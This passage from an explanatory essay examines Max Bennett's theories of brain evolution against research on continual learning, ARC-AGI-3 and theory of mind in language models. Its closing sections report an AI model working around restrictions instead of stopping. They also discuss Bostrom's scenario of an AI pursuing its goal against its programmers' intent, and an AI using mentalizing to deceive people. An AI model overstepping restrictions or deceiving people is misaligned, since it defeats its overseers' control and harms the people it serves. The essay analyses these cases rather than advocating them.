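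The second part, continual backpropagation, works like ordinary backpropagation but keeps adding new units with random weights. Sutton says this is needed because a network starts with a variety of random weights and loses that variety as it trains. The method mainly addresses loss of plasticity rather than forgetting. A network loses plasticity when earlier training makes it worse at learning new things. Sutton has not yet combined the two parts but hopes to do so in the next couple of years.

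If Sutton is right, Bennett's guess that backpropagation will stay is correct, and developers can't simply switch on continual learning in today's LLMs. Javed said they would have to train a new model from scratch, because the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires knowledge.

Javed also accepted that a limited kind of continual learning already exists. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its autocomplete model from the behaviour of its users. It pools data from many people into large batches, which avoids the damage of training on a single example. But a user can't train their own copy on something that only they want it to learn.

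### Discovering unknown rules in ARC-AGI-3

According to the show's description, Bennett thinks GPT can't run experiments. That claim is easier to check than claims about forgetting. One relevant test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player gets no instructions, so it has to try things, work out the rules and the goal from what happens, and plan a way to win.

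*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, reports that people could solve all the environments, while frontier models at first scored under 1%. It attributes the gap partly to how the models explored and revised their hypotheses, the weakness Bennett had described.

That changed within months. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol with settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history into a shorter one. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

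ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between turns. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the adapted setup as 100%.

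A system could in principle score highly by trying everything. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that did much better than the LLMs of its time by systematically tracking the states it had visited. GPT-6 Astra used far fewer actions, and on 96% of levels it used fewer than the median person whom ARC Prize tested. It also wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. This is good evidence that an LLM can form hypotheses, test them and build a model of an unfamiliar world.

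A narrower form of Bennett's argument still holds. The games are simple compared with a kitchen, and they never give false information. An agent that misreads a rule can repeat the move and see what happens, but the games don't test whether it would reject a false statement from a person or a document. Developers may also have trained on similar games, a risk that the foundation's paper raises about its earlier benchmarks. And the agents learned the rules without any change to their weights.

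### Memory outside the weights

LLMs can learn within a conversation, which is called in-context learning, because everything in the current input affects what they produce next. A user can explain a new concept and the model can apply it straight away. This carries no risk of catastrophic forgetting because the weights stay fixed. But as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* puts it, what the model has learned "vanishes when the conversation ends".

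A chatbot can work around this by saving facts about a user in a separate database and loading them into later conversations. Transformer likens this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself instead. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that such memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using it. Models can still misuse the stored notes. The post describes how Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a note about an apple when it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored it.

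In practice, these tools give Bennett much of what he asked for, since a user can now tell an LLM something once and expect it to come up again. Their main limit is how much text a model can take in at once. Several models can take in between one and two million tokens, the short pieces of text that LLMs process, and two million tokens is about 25 novels. An agent that took in 30,000 tokens a day would reach two million in 67 days. After that, it would have to summarise or search its notes, and might miss something it needed.

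Notes are also a poor substitute for practice. Javed gave the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet, replacing a skill they had relied on all their lives. A written reminder to look down wouldn't be enough to teach them this. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* makes a similar point about mathematicians, who learn each new concept faster because of the hundreds they have already mastered. The post describes this cumulative learning as the area where LLMs are still weakest.

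How much continual learning matters depends on the job. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that further scaling will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it", with no need to solve continual learning separately. For an assistant that answers questions and writes software, he may well be right. Sutton objects that the world is far too large for any training run to cover, so an agent will always meet things its weights didn't prepare it for. That is a bigger concern for a robot, which meets new objects and whose motors wear out, than for a chatbot.

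Researchers are also trying to move knowledge from the context into the weights. In a method called context distillation, they train a model to respond without its notes as it would with them. An agent could take notes during the day and train on them at night, mixed with older material to prevent forgetting. This would be close to Bennett's idea of an AI that has to sleep. For now, updating a large model every night, separately for each user, is expensive and technically difficult.

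## Theory of mind and understanding what people mean

An assistant could remember everything its user said and still misunderstand what the user wanted. Bennett thinks people avoid this through mentalizing, the fourth breakthrough in his account of how brains evolved. In *How did human brains get runaway intelligence?*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Inner Cosmos, he told the neuroscientist David Eagleman that primates have bigger brains than their way of life seems to require. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar offered an explanation when he found that primates with larger social groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. Other mammals don't show this pattern. A gazelle reaches the top of its herd by being strong, but an ape needs allies, which it can win more easily if it can tell what others want and know.

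### A model of the simulation

Besides being larger, the early primate brain had a new area at the front of the neocortex, the granular prefrontal cortex, and a few new areas farther back. Bennett infers what the granular area does from its wiring, which he described to The Cognitive Revolution. An older frontal area, which rats also have, receives signals from structures such as the hippocampus, and the granular area receives its signals from that older area. So Bennett says the newer neocortex models the older one, which would let a primate think about its own thinking.

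Wiring alone is weak evidence for this, since one area can process another's output without modelling it. Brain damage provides better evidence. In one of Bennett's favourite studies, researchers asked patients to write a short story set in the future. Patients with damage to the hippocampus could describe themselves in the story but gave little detail about the world around them. Patients with damage to the granular prefrontal cortex described a detailed world but struggled to imagine themselves in it. These patients are also bad at keeping track of what other people know. Macaques lose the ability to judge what someone else knows when researchers temporarily shut down the same area.

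Bennett thinks this one ability explains three things primates do well. The first is theory of mind, because a primate can imagine itself in another's position and work out what it would know or want there.

Imitation also depends on inferring what someone is trying to do. Engineers who trained self-driving cars to copy human drivers found that the cars failed as soon as they drifted off course, because good drivers rarely drift and so had not shown them how to recover. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, got better results with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works out the expert's goal and then trains itself to achieve it. He used it to teach a helicopter aerobatic tricks. Bennett thinks primates do something similar, which would explain why, when researchers teach one member of a troop a trick with a rake, the others soon pick it up.

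The third ability is planning for future needs, as people do when they buy a week's food without being hungry. Bennett borrows an idea from the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf, who suggested that imagining your own future thirst uses the same machinery as imagining someone else's. In one experiment, researchers let squirrel monkeys and rats choose between a small treat followed by water and a larger treat followed by a long wait for water. The treats caused thirst, and the researchers adjusted the amounts to make both species about equally thirsty. The monkeys chose the smaller treat even though they weren't thirsty yet, but the rats did not.

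### What chimpanzees know about goggles

The experiment that best fits Bennett's account used two pairs of goggles. A chimpanzee first played with both and could learn that only one pair was see-through. Two people then put on one pair each and held out food. The chimpanzee went to the person who could see. Nobody had rewarded it for approaching one kind of goggles, so it seems to have used its own experience of wearing them to work out what someone else could see.

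A sceptic could reply that the chimpanzee had learned only that nothing useful happens while that pair covers someone's eyes. It would then make the same choice without any idea of what another mind contains. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Researchers taught apes or monkeys that a marked box contained food. An experimenter then marked one box on purpose and let the marker fall on another as if by accident. Both boxes had the same mark, but the animals chose the one marked on purpose. Still, they might have responded to the difference between a steady movement and a clumsy one.

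Bennett acknowledges that primatologists disagree about how much such results prove. He considers the evidence of planning for future needs the weakest of the three, and says it is controversial whether chimpanzees teach their young. Under Morgan's canon, a long-standing rule in animal research, scientists should explain behavior by a simpler ability where one is sufficient. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing LLMs in the same spirit, by building up varied evidence that rules out simpler explanations such as learned associations.

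### Paperclips and unstated wishes

Bennett argues that listeners need mentalizing as much as speakers do, because words carry so little of what a speaker means. He told Lux Capital that language is "a huge compression of what's actually being communicated", and that the listener has to fill in the rest. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which someone asks a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth and then much of space into paperclips. A human manager given the same instruction would guess that the owner wanted a productive factory and also wanted to stay alive.

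In *What Brains of the Past Teach Us About the AI of the Future*, Bennett treats the disaster as a failure to infer intent. The last part is headed "The secret to AI safety lives in monkey brains." He argues that safe AI will need a reliable understanding of how human minds work, which is why he is interested in the primate neocortex as a blueprint.

Bennett's own account of mentalizing makes this blueprint hard to use. He says primates understand others by imagining themselves in the same situation, which works because their minds are alike. He told Eagleman that this won't work for an AI, because its preferences may be nothing like ours. If an AI used its own preferences to predict what you want, it could be confident and wrong. It would need some other way to learn what people want, and Bennett leaves open what that would be.

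### Learning about minds from text

LLMs may already have a way to predict what people will do without having minds of their own. Bennett had expected such systems to be bad at this, but by 2024 he accepted that he was wrong. He told Lux Capital that a child can't read a million word problems about other people's beliefs before having to deal with those people, but developers can train an LLM on millions. The model's performance may then be hard to tell apart from a person's.

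Bennett still doubted that AI models understand other minds in the same way people do, and he worried about where they would fail. The robot he imagined helping old people at home might misjudge what they meant or knew, and it would have to notice when to comfort someone without being asked. He told Eagleman that scientists define theory of mind by how it works, so a high score on word problems doesn't prove that a model has it. When Eagleman made up new problems for GPT-4, it got about 60% right, sometimes solving several in a row before making a mistake that no person would make.

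Behavioural tests can't settle part of the dispute, because Bennett defines theory of mind as imagining yourself in someone else's place. By that definition, a system that predicts people perfectly by another method doesn't have theory of mind. But his prediction that LLMs will be brittle can be tested, and researchers have tested it extensively.

### False beliefs and transparent bags

The usual test of theory of mind is a story in which a character believes something false. In one version, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and the character reads the label without seeing inside. In another, someone moves an object while the character is out of the room. A person with theory of mind uses the character's false belief to predict what the character will do.

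The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave such stories to 11 LLMs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski's figures changed greatly between versions of the study. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) gives 93% for a version of GPT-3.5, while *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* reports 35% for the same model and 90% for GPT-4. His published study included control stories to catch models using simple shortcuts. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in LLMs or the classic tests don't measure it.

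In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman gave reasons to doubt the first possibility. He made small changes to the test stories that removed the character's false belief. In one, the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and the label no longer matters. GPT-3.5 often answered as if nothing had changed. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) gives a similar example. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. In the altered story, Natalie never leaves the room, so she should look in box B. ChatGPT still answered that she would try box A first, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually end.

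*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and colleagues, 2024) compared LLMs with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did at least as well on irony and hints. It did worse only at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could make the necessary inference but was too cautious to commit to it. LLaMA2, an open model from Meta, appeared to beat people on the faux pas test, but only because it tended to assume that speakers were ignorant. A model's score on such a test can therefore understate or overstate its ability.

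### Is the brittleness still there?

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on the classic tests. In an experiment reported in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers after someone had moved an object. GPT-5 gave a probability of almost 100% to the place where the character believed the object was, whether the model reasoned briefly or at length. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, gave that place only 12–35%.

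Models still get some altered stories wrong. Ullman's examples had been public for years, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new ones based on the same principles. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which reason before answering. Claude averaged 71% on the 14 altered stories with its reasoning on and 50% with it off. The researchers think reasoning helps a model find an answer it could already reach, rather than giving it a new kind of social understanding.

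No model fully solved the alteration that used transparent containers, as Ullman had, or the one in which an object ended up on top of something instead of inside it. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu should see it there when he comes back, but Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and predicted that he would look on the chest. GPT-5 earned half marks for the transparent containers and none for the objects on top. The other models earned no marks for either.

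De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the room to notice that the flower is in plain view. If so, the failure supports Bennett's ordering, in which mentalizing builds on simulating. The models applied the rule about beliefs but did not account for what Adu could see. However, the researchers wrote only two stories for each kind of change and did not test them on people. Some people might also answer that Adu would look in the chest, since he left the flower there.

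Reasoning can even make one bias worse. De Haan and colleagues include results from an earlier comparison by Hyunwoo Kim and others, which used reworded false-belief stories and controls in which the character is not mistaken. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, got 99.5% of the false-belief questions right but only 28.5% of the controls. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, got 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the controls right. It looks as if o3-mini, like the models in Ullman's study, had learned to expect a false belief whether or not there was one.

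A model may also correctly identify what someone believes but fail to use that to predict what they will do. For example, a shopper who picks up a sealed tube of mouldy crisps will probably pay for them, because she can't know about the mould. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested small open models on these two steps separately. Llama 3.1 8B recognised the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, since each question had two possible answers. The model probably based its predictions on facts the character didn't know, as if the shopper could see the mould.

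When Saxena and colleagues reminded the model of the character's state of mind, its predictions improved to 63.2%. Adding a little training on a related question brought them to 69.7%. The model therefore had much of the ability but wasn't using it. This matters for Bennett's care robot example, because a test specifies which character to think about, while a robot in someone's home has to realise for itself that the person doesn't know the floor is wet. Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so its scores are little guide to how often they would make this mistake.

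Other experiments have looked for representations of beliefs inside the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which researchers gave false-belief stories to two models with about seven billion parameters each. The researchers could identify both what the character believed and what was true from the models' internal activity. Changing the activity along the directions they had found changed the models' answers. This is evidence against the view that LLMs only match the wording of familiar stories, though it doesn't show that they imagine themselves in the character's place. The representation of the character's belief was less stable than the representation of the truth, and shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt.

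Bennett was right to expect both strong performance and brittleness, but the failures have become narrower. A model that misplaces a flower in a trick story may still understand an ordinary request very well. If asked what a factory's owner meant by an instruction to maximise paperclip production, few LLMs today would say the owner was permitting them to destroy the Earth.

### Understanding a wish and acting on it

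An AI could understand exactly what the factory's owner meant and make the paperclips anyway. Bostrom himself raised this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI that is given the goal of making people happy and does so by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The AI might well understand that its programmers had not meant this. But its goal would be to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so their intentions would matter to it only where they helped or hindered that goal.

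Bennett describes a person who hears the request for paperclips as inferring the speaker's preferences and then trying to satisfy them, but he doesn't discuss the step between the two. Someone can infer another person's preferences without trying to satisfy them, as a poker player does when he works out what an opponent wants and uses the knowledge to win. Ng's helicopter pursued the goal it inferred from the experts because its engineers had designed it to do so.

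The primates in Bennett's own examples also use theory of mind to deceive each other. In the 1970s, psychologist Emil Menzel showed a chimpanzee called Belle where he had hidden food in a one-acre enclosure. Another chimpanzee, Rock, kept taking it from her, so she waited until he looked away before going to the food. Rock began to look away on purpose, then turn and run after her. Belle responded by leading him in the wrong direction and doubling back. Bennett calls this more an anecdote than a rigorous study, but it illustrates his view that mentalizing evolved in a political contest. An AI with the same skill could use it to help people or to deceive them.

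A weaker version of Bennett's claim is true. An AI that misunderstands people can harm them by accident even if it means well, so safety requires some understanding of intent. That understanding isn't enough, because developers also have to make the AI act on what people want, and they can't learn how to do that from the primate neocortex.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping. This behaviour alone doesn't show whether Claude understood that people wanted it to stop. It might have recognised the purpose of a restriction and carried on regardless, which would be the problem Bostrom described. Or it might have mistaken the restriction for a technical fault and assumed that the user cared most about finishing the task, which would be the kind of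 failure to infer intent that worries Bennett. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how Claude interpreted the restriction at the time.
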